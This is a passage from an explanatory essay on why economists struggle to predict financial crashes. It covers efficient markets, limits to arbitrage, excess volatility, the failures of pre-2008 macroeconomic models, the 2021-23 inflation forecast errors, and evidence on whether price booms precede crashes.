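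In a sequel to his review, Fama (1991) accepted the point about costs, treating the absence of information and trading costs as a precondition for the strong version of the hypothesis. A secret formula is also little help to the public, whose expectations of economists were the subject of Lucas's article.

A public forecast may not move prices much if investors doubt it. In September 2026, James Reilly of the research firm Capital Economics predicted that the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, would reach 8,250 by the end of the year and then fall 21 per cent to 6,500 by the end of 2027. Ma (2026) reported in *Stocks are in a late-stage bubble and poised to crash 21%* that 8,250 was 7.7 per cent above that Friday's close, which puts the close at about 7,660. Reilly was repeating an earlier forecast, so investors had already had time to act on it.

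If everyone had trusted Reilly, the index would already have been much closer to 6,500. Nobody would have paid 8,250 in December for shares that they knew would be worth 6,500 a year later, so the whole forecast could come true only if most investors doubted it. They may still have given it some weight. Ignoring dividends and required returns, 7,660 is the right price for investors who think Reilly has a one-in-ten chance of being right and otherwise expect the index to end 2027 at about 7,790. A fall of 21 per cent spread over a year could also be too gradual to count as a crash.

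Investors have good reason to doubt forecasters who have been right once or twice. If 1,000 commentators each pick one of the next ten years at random for the next crash, about 100 will be right, and about 10 will be right again the next time. Fama made this complaint about Robert Shiller, the economist famous for warning of both the dot-com and housing bubbles. WNIN's *What's a Bubble* (2013) reports that Fama said he would be convinced if Shiller predicted the next ten bubbles, and that Shiller thought he probably could if he lived long enough.

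Shiller's joke points to a gap in Lucas's argument. In saying "now or ever", Lucas assumes that investors would recognise a reliable formula. But if a crash comes once a decade, a formula needs fifty years to predict five of them correctly. For most of that time, the formula could be reliable without investors having enough evidence to trust it, and prices would not fall early until they did.

Investors also have less reason to sell if the predicted date is vague. Suppose everyone knows that a 30 per cent crash comes once every five years on average, with the same chance each week. The expected loss is about 0.12 per cent a week, or 6 per cent a year. Investors will accept this if shares rise enough in the weeks without a crash, but they wouldn't if they knew which week the crash would come.

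### Why informed traders may not sell

Lucas also assumed that people who know a price is too high can act on it. Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama, Efficient Markets, and the Nobel Prize* describes the mechanism as competition. Traders who see that an asset is worth more than its price buy it until the price catches up. If it is worth less than its price, they have to sell it, and those who don't own it have to borrow it first, which is called selling short. Short sellers profit if they can buy the asset back for less than they sold it for.

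Selling short was harder than buying when Edward Miller wrote *A Simple Counter-Example to the Random Walk Theory* in 1979. Under New York Stock Exchange rules, the lender of the shares kept the money from the sale and paid no interest on it. A short seller could therefore make money only if the total return on the shares, including dividends, was below zero. If investors required a return of 8 per cent and a share was going to return 2 per cent, it was overpriced, but selling it short would still lose money. This explains how moderate overpricing can last. It is a weaker objection to Lucas's argument, because selling short before a 30 per cent crash would have been very profitable even under those rules, and people who already owned the shares could sell them.

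Lack of money is a more serious obstacle. In *The Limits of Arbitrage*, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) pointed out that most arbitrageurs, the traders who exploit price differences, work with other people's money. In their example, two identical contracts on German government bonds sell for 240,000 marks in London and 245,000 in Frankfurt. An arbitrageur who buys in London and sells in Frankfurt is certain to profit in the end. But if the Frankfurt price first rises to 250,000, she has to pay 5,000 marks immediately, and if she can't, she has to close the trade at a loss.

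Her clients can make this worse. They often don't understand the trade and see only that she is losing money, so they may withdraw their money just when the opportunity is best. In a small example based on Shleifer and Vishny's model, nervous investors put 70 into a bond that will certainly be worth 100 in two years. Funds that know its true value put in another 20, so the bond costs 90. A year later the nervous investors are more nervous and will put in only 60.

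If the funds' clients stay, the price falls to about 77. If clients withdraw another 1 per cent of their original money for every 1 per cent the funds lose, the price falls to 72 and the funds have only 12 left. The bond is now certain to gain 39 per cent in a year, but the people who know this can't afford to buy more. The price has fallen by a fifth without any bad news about the bond. The reverse can happen to a fund that bets against an overpriced share too early.

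Abreu and Brunnermeier (2003), in *Bubbles and Crashes*, went further by assuming that informed traders together have enough money to correct the price. In their model, overconfident investors keep pushing an asset's price up after it has passed its fundamental value. Groups of informed traders notice the overpricing one after another, and no trader knows whether she was among the first or the last to notice. The bubble bursts once enough of them have sold, or at a final date if they haven't.

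A trader who has noticed the bubble wants to sell just before the others do. If the overpriced asset earns 2 per cent a month more than safer investments and would lose 30 per cent in a crash, holding it for another month is profitable on average as long as the chance of a crash that month is below about 6 per cent. Informed traders therefore wait, and the bubble can keep growing long after they all know about it. It can survive even when they are certain that it has a final date, because they don't know exactly when that date is.

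Abreu and Brunnermeier compared this with the behavior of fund managers in the dot-com boom. Stanley Druckenmiller, who ran George Soros's $8.2 billion Quantum Fund, knew that technology shares were overvalued but held them anyway. He resigned in April 2000. "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth," he said. The Tiger fund refused to buy technology shares and closed because its returns fell behind those of funds that did.

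These models are a good answer to the claim that informed traders will always correct a wrong price, but a much weaker one to Lucas's claim about the formula. A fund that knows the crash is a week away needs its clients to be patient for only a week. In Abreu and Brunnermeier's model, the bubble lasts because traders can't coordinate their selling, and even unimportant news can burst it by giving them a common signal. A trusted public formula would be an excellent signal, so the price would fall early in their model too.

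### Do share prices move too much?

Lucas accepted that researchers had found exceptions to the efficient-market hypothesis, but thought them "too small to matter" for macroeconomic analysis and forecasting. The best-known evidence against him concerns the stock market as a whole. In *Do Stock Prices Move Too Much to be Justified by Subsequent Changes in Dividends?*, Shiller (1981) asked whether the dividends companies later paid could explain the swings in American share prices between 1871 and 1979.

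For each year, Shiller calculated p\*, the value that shares would have had if investors had known all future dividends. (He had to assume a value for dividends after 1979, but this hardly affects the early decades.) If the actual price, p, is the best forecast of p\*, then

p\* = p + u

where u is the forecast error. In a good forecast, the error is unrelated to the forecast itself, since otherwise forecasters could use the relationship to do better. The variances then add up:

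variance of p\* = variance of p + variance of u

The variance of u can't be negative, so prices should never vary more than p\* does. Any good forecast likewise varies no more than the thing it forecasts. If a coin toss pays either 0 or 100, the best forecast is 50 every time, although the payments vary widely.

Share prices broke this rule. By Shiller's estimates, they were five to thirteen times too volatile for news about dividends to explain. The crash of 1929–32 is the clearest case. Dividends on the shares in the Standard and Poor's index were substantially below their long-run trend only in 1933, 1934, 1935 and 1938, and then by just 10 to 25 per cent.

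Defenders of efficient markets mainly reply that Shiller assumed investors always require the same return. Small changes in the required return have large effects on prices. If a share pays $4 next year and its dividend grows by 4 per cent a year, investors who require 8 per cent will pay 4 / (0.08 − 0.04) = $100. If they become more worried and require 9 per cent, they will pay only $80. At 12 per cent they will pay $50, so the price can halve without any news about dividends. Shiller had considered this and calculated that required returns would have had to vary a great deal to explain the movements in prices.

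Nobody can tell from prices alone whether a market is efficient, because the return investors require cannot be observed. Any test of market efficiency is therefore also a test of some theory of required returns. If the test fails, the market may be inefficient, the theory may be wrong, or both. Economists call this the joint-hypothesis problem. Fama warned in 1970 that the results of such tests depend partly on the theory of returns they use.

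The problem makes Shiller's evidence against the hypothesis inconclusive, but it also limits how much favourable tests can support it. Lucas relied on Fama's tests, which he said "came out very favourably". Most of that literature, as Shiller noted, tested whether traders could find opportunities for profit. Such tests don't establish that the level of the whole market is justified, because a market can be very hard to beat and still be badly mispriced, as the Blanchard–Watson bubble shows.

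Shiller may have overestimated excess volatility. Anghel and Caraiani (2021) reappraised his work in *Stock Prices Still Move Too Much For Dividends But Less So* and still found excess volatility, but less than he had. Neither result helps predict when a crash will happen, and Shiller did not claim to have found a trading rule that beats buying and holding shares.

The British economist John Kay agreed with Lucas that there could be no objective basis for predicting that Lehman Brothers would go into liquidation on 15 September 2008, because people would have acted on the prediction and Lehman would probably have failed straight away. But he rejected Lucas's claim that departures from market efficiency were too small to matter, asking how anyone could know that before a crisis. Some investors did predict the crisis, and Kay thought economists could learn from them, including why it was so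 hard to keep betting against the market through quarter after quarter of losses.

### What the argument rules out

Lucas's argument implies that if investors know and trust a forecast that a traded asset's price is very likely to fall sharply within a short, definite period, the price will not stay high until then. This holds even in models where prices are badly wrong, provided that enough traders are free to sell.

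Even if this argument is right, someone can still estimate that the chance of a crash this year is 15 per cent rather than the usual 5 per cent. Ed Yardeni, a Wall Street veteran whom Ma also quoted, made this type of forecast in September 2026 when he raised his odds of a bad outcome for shares in the rest of the decade from 20 to 30 per cent. Investors could agree with him and still hold their shares.

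Economists can also predict low returns over many years. If investors come to require 4 per cent a year instead of 8, a $100 investment will on average grow to $148 in ten years instead of $216. An economist could correctly predict a poor decade without knowing whether it would include a crash. She could also make a conditional forecast, such as how far share prices would fall if interest rates rose by 2 percentage points. As long as nobody knows whether rates will rise, such a forecast gives investors no reason to sell everything today.

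### Is it futile to puncture bubbles?

Lucas thought the main lesson for policy was that it is futile to rely on officials to spot and burst bubbles. "If these people exist, we will not be able to afford them," he wrote, since anyone with that skill could presumably earn a fortune by trading.

The joke works only if recognising bubbles is profitable. In the Blanchard–Watson example, an analyst who knows that a share is 50 per cent too expensive can't make money on average, because the bubble grows just fast enough to offset the risk of a collapse. Druckenmiller and the managers of the Tiger fund were right that technology shares were overvalued, but they still lost money. A central bank could therefore employ people who recognise bubbles without having to outbid hedge funds.

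A central bank that wanted to burst a bubble would not have to predict when it would burst on its own, because the bank would choose the date. It might need little more than a public statement if informed traders are only waiting for a signal to sell together.

The better reason for caution is that officials may see a bubble where there is none. In the earlier example, a share that pays $4 is worth $100 to investors who require 8 per cent and $133 to investors who require 7 per cent. An official who believes that the required return is still 8 per cent will conclude that the share is a third too expensive, and may cause a needless crash. Raising interest rates, the usual tool, also hurts builders and manufacturers who have no part in the bubble.

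Lucas compared taking measures in 2007 on the scale of those that came later to turning abruptly off the road in case an oncoming car swerved into your lane. Whether the comparison is fair depends on how likely and how costly a crisis was, and on how much the measures would have cost and how well they would have worked. He gave no figures for these. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a crisis that would cost 10 per cent of a year's output, so the expected loss is 1 per cent. A policy that is sure to prevent the crisis is then worthwhile if it costs less than 1 per cent of a year's output, and a policy that might fail would have to cost even less.

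Lucas said that all a driver can do is "keep your eyes open and hope for the best". But drivers also wear seat belts, even though they have no idea which car will swerve. Similarly, a regulator can make banks fund more of their lending with shareholders' money, so that they can survive a large fall in prices whenever it comes. To do this, she only needs to know that crashes happen and roughly how large they can be.

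## What did macroeconomic models miss in 2008, and have they improved?

The simulations that Lucas defended in 2009 left out the possibility that falling house prices would set off a banking crisis. Economists have since shown that a model with credit markets could have tracked much of the slump once bond prices reflected serious trouble, but none of these models forecast the crash itself.

### The Mishkin simulations

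In *Housing and the Monetary Transmission Mechanism*, Mishkin (2007) asked what would happen if American house prices fell by 20 per cent over 2007 and 2008. He used FRB/US, the Federal Reserve's main model of the economy, which is less tightly based on theory than a DSGE model. He considered 20 per cent a very large fall by American standards, since real house prices had dropped only 16 per cent in the slump of 1979–82.

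In FRB/US, homeowners who lose a dollar of wealth eventually cut their yearly spending by 3.75 cents. A family whose $300,000 house loses a fifth of its value is $60,000 poorer, so it eventually spends $2,250 less a year. Mishkin also tried a version with stronger housing effects, in which the cut in spending was twice as large and came one and a half times as fast, and past falls in house prices made people less willing to buy. He ran both versions with the Federal Reserve following its usual rule for interest rates, and again with the best possible response. The table gives the largest fall in output, compared with what it would have been otherwise.

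| Version of the model | Usual interest rate rule | Best possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| Stronger housing effects | 1.5% | 0.5% |

When The Economist attacked Mishkin's simulations in 2009, it quoted the 0.25 per cent, the mildest of the four results. The worst is six times as large, but still far smaller than the actual fall in American output, which was about 4 per cent between the end of 2007 and the middle of 2009. Unemployment reached 10 per cent, but with the best policy it rose by no more than 0.2 percentage points in the simulations.

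The results were mild partly because homeowners in the model cut their spending slowly, which gave the Federal Reserve plenty of time to lower interest rates. The model was also approximately linear. In the published version of his talk, Mishkin said that a 20 per cent rise in house prices would have the same effects in the opposite direction. Banking crises are not symmetrical in this way. If a bank has $5 of its own money behind every $100 of loans, a 10 per cent loss on the loans makes it insolvent, while a 10 per cent gain only makes it richer.

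Mishkin acknowledged that FRB/US left out some of the ways housing affects the economy and that the Federal Reserve's models could not fully explain the recent boom and bust in house building. He warned that following such models blindly would be dangerous. He also said housing might play a bigger part in this episode than in earlier financial crises, which he blamed mainly on other kinds of lending. But he described American banks as "well positioned to withstand stressful market conditions".

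### Was "conditional on no crisis" a good defence?

Lucas replied that the simulations were forecasts of what to expect if no crisis occurred. This describes the calculations fairly, because nothing in them resembled a crisis, but it describes what Mishkin told his audience less fairly. Mishkin presented the results as evidence that central banks "have the tools to limit the negative effects" of a fall in house prices, without adding that this held only if the banks survived.

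The larger problem is that a fall in house prices makes a banking crisis more likely. Suppose a 20 per cent fall has a one-in-five chance of causing a crisis, and that output drops by 6 per cent if it does and 0.5 per cent if it doesn't. The average loss is then 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.6 per cent of output, and three quarters of it comes from the crisis, which the simulation left out. A forecast of a 0.5 per cent loss "if there is no crisis" would be correct, but a central bank that planned around it would greatly underestimate the risk from falling house prices.

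Lucas's defence therefore works against the complaint that Mishkin failed to predict the events of September 2008, but not against the complaint that the model offered no way to study how a housing slump might bring down banks, or what would happen to jobs if it did. An economist can study both without knowing when a crash will happen. Mishkin had nearly the right idea. He recommended that central banks explore bad scenarios, as supervisors do when they stress-test banks, without trying to predict when a bubble will burst, but his own scenario left out the most dangerous part, the damage to banks.

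### Did the Lucas critique keep banks out of the models?

In *How Did Economists Get It So Wrong?*, Krugman (2009) argued that failing to predict the crisis was the least of the profession's problems. He was more troubled that economists had been blind to the possibility of such a collapse, and he quoted Lucas's 2003 statement that the "central problem of depression-prevention has been solved". This criticism is stronger than the usual complaint about forecasts, because the efficient-market argument concerns only the timing of a crash and does not excuse overlooking the possibility of one.

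Shiller (2009), in Project Syndicate's *Reinventing Economics*, blamed the failure to foresee the crisis on the assumption that people are fully rational. His example was Frank Smets and Raf Wouters's DSGE model of the euro area. The model precisely lists the outside shocks that drive the economy but leaves out bubbles, in which rising prices encourage people to buy and so push prices up further. Colander, Goldberg and colleagues (2009), in *The Financial Crisis and the Systemic Failure of the Economics Profession*, added that economists may have helped cause the crisis as well as missing it.

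Kay (2011), in *The State of Economics*, came closest to blaming the Lucas critique. He argued that economists had come to demand that every model be consistent, with all its claims resting on one complete theory of the economy, and rigorous, with every conclusion deduced from stated assumptions. Journals would reject anything else as "ad hoc". Economists therefore built complete artificial worlds, which Kay compared to the computer game Grand Theft Auto. On this view, an economist who knew that banks mattered, but couldn't derive their behaviour from people's tastes and the available technology, had to leave banks out.

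The Bank of England's experience gives this charge some support. In 2004 it replaced its older, looser model with a DSGE model called BEQM. The Economist reported that BEQM did not try to include banks, and that its designers admitted it was not directly useful where banks were of primary importance. In *The future of macroeconomics*, Hendry and Muellbauer (2017) judge that BEQM clearly failed during and after the crisis.

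But FRB/US was not a DSGE model, and Mishkin's simulations with it also went wrong. Hendry and Muellbauer write that the Bank of England's older model had considerable flaws, many of which FRB/US shared. Relaxing the requirement for theoretical foundations would not by itself have put a banking crisis into the models.

Economists could also include credit without giving up those foundations. Bernanke, Mark Gertler and Simon Gilchrist published a DSGE model with a "financial accelerator" in 1999. Suppose a firm owns machines worth $100 and owes $50, so its own stake is $50. If the price of machines falls by 20 per cent, they are worth $80 and the firm's stake is $30. It now owes $1.67 for every dollar of its own, up from $1. Lenders can't easily check what the firm does with their money, so they charge it more interest when its stake shrinks. The firm then buys fewer machines, and their price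 falls further. The model still has no bank runs, but in it a fall in asset prices harms the wider economy.

Mishkin described this mechanism in his paper, but his version with stronger housing effects enlarged only the effects on spending and on the cost of owning a house.

According to The Economist, few central banks used such models because they are hard to work with and because economists often choose assumptions for convenience. Del Negro, Hasegawa and Schorfheide suggest another reason. They compared the forecasts of DSGE models with and without credit markets from 1992 to 2011, and found that the models with credit did better in times of financial distress. An economist choosing a model during the calm years before 2007 would have seen less benefit from adding credit. Even in those years, the model with credit had a substantial weight in the best combination of the two, and this weight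 rose before Lehman failed.

The Lucas critique probably made banks harder to add to macroeconomic models, since economists had to derive the banks' behaviour from first principles. But the calm years before 2008 made adding banks seem unnecessary, even to economists who built their models less strictly from first principles.

### Forecasting the slump after the crash

Lucas also claimed that after Lehman failed, models like Mishkin's, combined with new information, gave very accurate estimates of how far private spending would fall over the next two quarters. The evidence on DSGE models is mixed. *DSGE + financial frictions = macro that works?* (Noahpinion, 2013) cites work by Volker Wieland and Maik Wolters in which such models failed to forecast the deep recession even after the financial crisis had happened.

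Del Negro, Herbst and Schorfheide (2012) found that the result depends heavily on the model's data. They tested three versions of the Smets–Wouters model, fitted to American data. The first had no credit markets. The second added a financial accelerator and data on the credit spread, the extra interest that moderately risky companies pay compared with the government. The third added to the second the values of the spread and the Federal Reserve's interest rate for the quarter that had just ended, which are known long before the output figures.

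They gave each version only the data available on the day of the forecast, before later revisions. They compared its forecasts with those in the Blue Chip survey of professional forecasters.

| Date of forecast | No credit markets | With credit spreads | With the latest spreads | Professional forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 October 2007 | Growth near zero in early 2008 | Slightly weaker | Weaker still, with a chance above 25% of falling output | Growth of at least 0.5% a quarter |
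| 10 July 2008 | Weak 2008, rebound in 2009 | Slightly weaker 2008, no strong rebound | Slightly weaker 2008, no strong rebound | Weak 2008, rebound in 2009 |
| 10 January 2009 | Missed the collapse | No rebound, but missed the steep fall | Steep fall in late 2008 | Steep fall in late 2008 |

In the autumn of 2007, all three versions rightly forecast a weaker economy than professional forecasters did. But in July 2008, none of them predicted that output would fall by around 2 per cent in the last three months of that year. The two versions with credit spreads came closest. A fall that deep lay just outside their 90 per cent forecast range, which implies a probability of roughly one in twenty.

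The differences in January 2009 were due to the timing of the data. The version without credit markets had figures only up to September 2008, and Del Negro and colleagues described it as being in "la-la land". The version with ordinary spread data did little better, because Lehman failed two weeks before the end of the quarter. A spread of 3 points for eleven weeks and 5 points for the last two would average only 3.3 for the quarter. The panic appeared fully in the next quarter's average, which only the last version had.

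This success was modest, because the last quarter of 2008 was already over on 10 January 2009 and the model was estimating what had just happened. It matched the professionals, who by then had seen the news, and its makers called this "a small achievement". Del Negro and Schorfheide (2012), in *DSGE Model Based Forecasting*, found the same limit over a longer period. When they fed professional estimates of the quarter just ended into a model without credit markets, its typical error for output growth in that quarter fell from 0.58 to 0.43 percentage points, but its errors for later quarters hardly changed.

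*Inflation in the Great Recession and New Keynesian Models* (Del Negro, Giannoni and Schorfheide, 2014) offers better evidence that such a model can forecast. It uses a DSGE model with credit markets, of a type that existed before the crisis, estimated without data from after 2008. Once financial stress rose in the last quarter of 2008, the model predicted a sharp contraction and a modest, long-lasting fall in inflation. Both predictions were right, even though critics had argued that DSGE models could not explain why inflation fell so little in such a deep slump.

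All these tests were run after the crisis, when economists already knew to add data on credit spreads. An economist in 2008 would have had to choose this model over many others, when most economists were using models that left out credit. Lucas was therefore right that some models could estimate the slump well with the right information, but the standard DSGE models of the time could not.

None of this contradicts his claim about crashes. The credit spread is itself a market price, and it jumped because investors were already selling. Markets can fall in a day, while firms take months to cancel orders and lay off workers. This delay makes the slump easier to forecast than the crash.

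### When the average moves

David Hendry and Grayham Mizon explain bad forecasts in a way that needs neither a change of policy nor a missing bank. In their view, the culprit is the location shift, a sudden change in the average around which a variable moves. Hendry and Mizon (2012), in *Forecasting from Structural Econometric Models*, show how it works in a simple model:

x(t+1) = μ + ρx(t) + ε(t+1)

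Here x might be output or unemployment, and ε is a random shock. Over time x settles around an average of μ/(1 − ρ). If μ is 10 and ρ is 0.8, the average is 50. If ρ suddenly drops to 0.4, the average drops to about 17, but a forecaster who doesn't know this will keep using 0.8. The table shows x after the change, without the random shocks.

| Period after the change | Actual value | Forecast from the old model | Forecast from the latest change |
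|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 22.0 | 34.0 | 14.0 |
| 3 | 18.8 | 27.6 | 15.6 |
| 4 | 17.5 | 25.0 | 16.2 |

The old model's forecasts are too high every time. In periods 2 to 4 they are also higher than the latest observed value, because in the model x always moves back towards 50. A forecaster using this model predicts a recovery every quarter while the economy keeps sinking. Even after x settles near 17, she will still forecast about 23.

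The last column shows a simple fix, in which the forecaster adds 0.8 times the latest change to the latest value. She still misses the first fall completely, but her errors soon become small.

Hendry and Mizon tried the repair on British output. In February 2007 the Bank of England had forecast steady growth until the end of 2009, and a year later it expected a distinct slowdown. Output then fell at an annual rate of 9 per cent. Over the first five quarters of this period, starting in early 2008, the repair roughly halved the errors of a model fitted to earlier data. But in the years before 2008, its typical error was about 60 per cent larger than the model's. The 1970s forecasters whom Lucas respected did something similar when they lowered an equation's constant to correct for recent errors.

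Other changes do surprisingly little harm to forecasts. When Hendry and Mizon set the average to zero, halving ρ barely affected the forecasts. In another simulation, they raised μ from 10 to 50, halved ρ, and left a relevant variable out of the forecasting model. The forecasts were still fine because the changes offset each other, keeping the average at 100.

So neither a good forecast nor a bad one proves whether a model describes the economy correctly. Lucas had also separated forecasting from policy evaluation in 1976, but his reason was that a new policy changes people's decision rules. A location shift can ruin a forecast even when policy stays the same.

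Hendry and Mizon went on to argue that location shifts undermine the mathematics of DSGE models. VoxEU's *Why DSGEs crash during crises* explains that people in these models plan ahead on the assumption that their best guess today is also, on average, what their best guess will be tomorrow. This holds for a fair coin, whose chance of landing heads is 50 per cent today and tomorrow, but not if someone secretly swaps in a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Averages also shift in real economies. British unemployment moved around one average before 1914, a much higher one between the wars, a very low one until 1979, and a higher one again after that.

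The economics blog longandvariable replied that Hendry and Mizon's criticism applies to DSGE models with fixed parameters and variances, but that other DSGE models let both change over time. One example is Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez's model, in which price stickiness drifts. Such models help if the changes follow a pattern that people could have learned, but not if a change occurs to which nobody had assigned any probability.

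Hendry and Mizon say that nearly every kind of model in common use, including ordinary regressions, fails when a location shift occurs. DSGE models are more vulnerable in one respect, because they also assume that households and firms saw the change coming or understood it at once. Hendry and Mizon's remedy, according to the Oxford Martin School (2014), is to place economic theory inside a broader statistical model that can pick up past shifts and influences the theory left out. This should give better estimates, but it won't predict the next shift.

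### The inflation of 2021–2023

The next big forecasting failure was about inflation, and no financial crash came before it. In December 2020 the typical Federal Reserve policymaker expected American inflation of 1.8 per cent in 2021, but it was more than 5 per cent. A year later the typical forecast for 2022 was 2.6 per cent, and inflation was again more than 5 per cent. These forecasts draw on the policymakers' own judgement as well as models, but they were wrong in the way Hendry and Mizon describe, each time predicting that inflation would move back towards its old average of about 2 per cent.

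The Bank of England did no better. In August 2021 it expected British inflation to peak at about 4 per cent, but inflation reached 11.1 per cent in October 2022. Much of the error came from energy prices, which soared after Russia invaded Ukraine. Central banks usually base their energy price assumptions on the futures market, so the forecasts were wrong partly because those assumptions were wrong. Nobody should expect a central bank to predict gas prices better than traders do, for the same reason that nobody can reliably predict a crash in share prices. A central bank can still be at fault if it misjudges how far higher energy prices will feed into wages and other prices.

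The Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chair, to review its forecasting. He reported in April 2024 that its accuracy had worsened sharply, but that other central banks had done about as badly. He was more critical of the Bank's outdated software and of its main model, COMPASS, a DSGE model that had replaced BEQM after the financial crisis and had serious shortcomings. He recommended that the Bank rebuild its models, rely less on a single central forecast, and drop its fan charts, which show the uncertainty around a forecast as widening bands. He wanted to replace them with scenarios showing what would happen to inflation and interest rates if an important assumption proved wrong.

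The Bank began to follow this advice. Its May 2025 report set out one scenario in which global uncertainty weakened spending and another in which inflation lasted longer than expected. From November 2025 it also published each policymaker's reasons for their vote, so readers could see where the policymakers disagreed about the outlook.

Scenarios suit what economists can do because they are conditional forecasts and don't depend on guessing which shock will come. Mishkin's scenario, a 20 per cent fall in house prices, used a sensible shock, but the answer was still badly wrong because the model had no way for the shock to reach the banks.

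## Do booms in prices and credit give warning of a crash?

A warning that gives the odds of a crash but no date can remain accurate even in an efficient market. Economists have looked for such warnings mainly in rapid growth in asset prices and lending. The best results come when the two occur together, but they predict banking crises, which are not the same as market crashes.

### Industries that double in two years

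Fama doubts that anyone can spot a bubble in advance. In his Nobel lecture he defined one as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline", and he saw no evidence that the declines were predictable. Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018), in *Bubbles for Fama*, tested this on American industries. They looked for industries whose shares had returned at least 100 per cent in two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. They also required a return of at least 50 per cent over five years, to exclude recoveries from a slump. They found 40 such run-ups between 1928 and 2012.

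They defined a crash as a fall of at least 40 per cent from any point in the next two years. By this definition, 21 of the 40 industries (53 per cent) crashed, compared with a usual chance of 14 per cent in any two years. Most of the crashes were sudden, and in 17 of them the industry lost at least 20 per cent in a single month.

The chance of a crash rose with the size of the run-up, both in the United States and in a second sample of foreign industries. The "gained another 40%" column counts industries that beat safe government bills by at least 40 per cent over the next two years.

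| Rise over two years, at least | US run-ups | Crashed | Gained another 40% | Foreign run-ups | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 168 | 20% | 20% | 237 | 36% |
| 75% | 77 | 36% | 14% | 153 | 42% |
| 100% | 40 | 53% | 18% | 107 | 50% |
| 125% | 21 | 76% | 10% | 74 | 53% |
| 150% | 15 | 80% | 13% | 51 | 67% |

Fama was still mostly right about average returns. The 21 industries that crashed lost an average of 42 per cent over the two years after the run-up, and the other 19 gained 46 per cent, so the average return was zero. The whole market also earned zero over the same periods, so an investor would have gained nothing on average by moving her money from the booming industry into the market.

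But zero is a poor return for two years in shares. Industries normally earned 21 percentage points more than government bills over two years, but after these run-ups they earned 10 points less than bills. There were so few run-ups that this 10-point shortfall could be due to chance. Even so, the returns look normal only when compared with the overall market, which was also doing badly. After the largest run-ups abroad, of at least 150 per cent, industries also did worse than their local markets, by 14 points over two years.

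Timing was the other reason the warning was hard to profit from. In the 21 cases that ended in a crash, prices rose another 30 per cent on average after the industry first met the test, and peaked six months later. Software shares met it in March 1999. Someone who sold $100 of them short then would have been down $59 eleven months later, just before the shares fell 60 per cent. If she had been able to hold on for two years, she would have made $36. Software shares had also met the test in 1978 and 1992, and gained 128 and 42 per cent respectively over the following two years.

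The evidence is weaker than a count of 40 run-ups suggests, because industries tend to boom together. Cars, chemicals, electrical equipment and utilities all met the test in 1928 or 1929, and five more of the industries that crashed met it in 1999 or 2000. The 21 crashes fall into only about eight separate periods. Greenwood and colleagues allowed for this clustering in their statistics, but the foreign sample can't fully make up for it, since most of its data come from after 1995 and many countries shared the same booms.

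They also looked for signs that separate the run-ups that crash from those that don't. Crashes were more likely when share prices had become more volatile, when companies had issued a lot of new shares, when young firms had risen faster than old ones, and when most of the rise had come late. Heavy trading was common in both groups, so it didn't separate them. When researchers try many signs on 40 cases, some will seem to work by luck. After they corrected for this, at least five signs still predicted returns, and high volatility and share issuance also worked abroad.

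### Why other studies find a weaker warning

Studies of whole stock markets give less reason to expect a crash after a boom. In *Bubble Investing*, Goetzmann (2015) used yearly returns since 1900 for about forty countries, including some whose markets closed because of war or revolution. He found 72 cases in which a market doubled within a year. Only three of the 72 halved in the following year (Argentina in 1977, Austria in 1924 and Poland in 1994), while six doubled again. After five years, 15 per cent were at less than half their level at the end of the boom, and more than a quarter had doubled. There were 460 cases in which a market doubled over three years, and 10 per cent of these had halved five years later.

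Goetzmann described the chance of a crash after a boom as only slightly higher than usual. That description fits the slower booms, since about 6 per cent of markets halve in any five-year period. After the one-year booms, the chance was more than twice the usual level, but still low enough that an investor who sold after every boom would usually have regretted selling.

In *Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024*, Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler (2026) counted booms in a monthly index of 100 large American companies. They called a boom a bubble only if prices later lost the entire gain.

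| Rise over three years, at least | Months that qualified | Same rise again within five years | Whole gain lost within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 394 | 144 | 50 |
| 75% | 158 | 30 | 29 |
| 100% | 65 | 7 | 10 |

They concluded that further booms are more common than full reversals. This is clearly true of the 50 per cent booms, but after a doubling they counted more full reversals than further booms. They stress that neither count means much, because a single boom qualifies in many consecutive months, and the 65 months may come from only a few booms.

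Much of the disagreement with *Bubbles for Fama* comes from the definition of a crash. Shares in precious metal companies met the 100 per cent test in December 1979. With their price at that point set to 100, they climbed to 208 in nine months, fell by 48 per cent, and stood at 109 after two years. This counts as a crash if a crash is defined as a 40 per cent fall from the peak. A full reversal would have required a fall to below 50, the price before the boom.

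According to the published returns on the 40 American run-ups, only 8 of the industries stood, two years later, below half the price at which they had met the test. Counting only these as crashes lowers the crash rate from 53 to 20 per cent. Three of the 40 had doubled again, so halving was more common than doubling, the opposite of what Goetzmann found for national markets. Part of the remaining difference comes from his longer horizon, since the normal growth of share prices makes doubling more likely over five years.

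The rest probably comes from comparing industries with whole markets. Bad news about the demand for steel hits every steelmaker at once but may hardly affect the wider market. An industry's stocks also double in value far more easily than a whole market does. The American market has returned more than 100 per cent in two years only three times since 1925, which is too few to test the same rule. A warning that works for single industries may therefore be of little use in predicting the next crash in the S&P 500.

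Goetzmann and colleagues repeated the industry test on older data, with 52 booms between 1871 and 1938, and on an extended modern sample with 48. In both, prices were flat on average after the boom, as in the original study. But industries whose prices had doubled within one year were much more likely than usual to have another boom in the following year, and also more likely to crash. They concluded that a boom predicts high volatility in both directions.

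Greenwood and colleagues had considered and rejected this explanation. Among industries with equally volatile shares, those whose prices had doubled were still far more likely to crash, and a further large gain became less likely as the run-up grew. The two studies use different forecast periods, which may explain part of the conflict. The 21 industries that crashed had lost an average of only 5 per cent after one year, compared with 42 per cent after two, so a one-year test measures many of them while their prices are still near the peak.

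### When people borrow to pay for the boom

A price boom is more dangerous to the wider economy when people borrow to take part in it. If a family buys a $300,000 house with its own savings and the price falls by 10 per cent, the family loses $30,000, but nobody else loses money. If the family borrowed $285,000 of the price, it now owes $15,000 more than the house is worth, and the bank may lose money too. Rising prices also make banks more willing to lend, and the new loans push prices up further. Hyman Minsky and Charles Kindleberger described this cycle in the 1970s.

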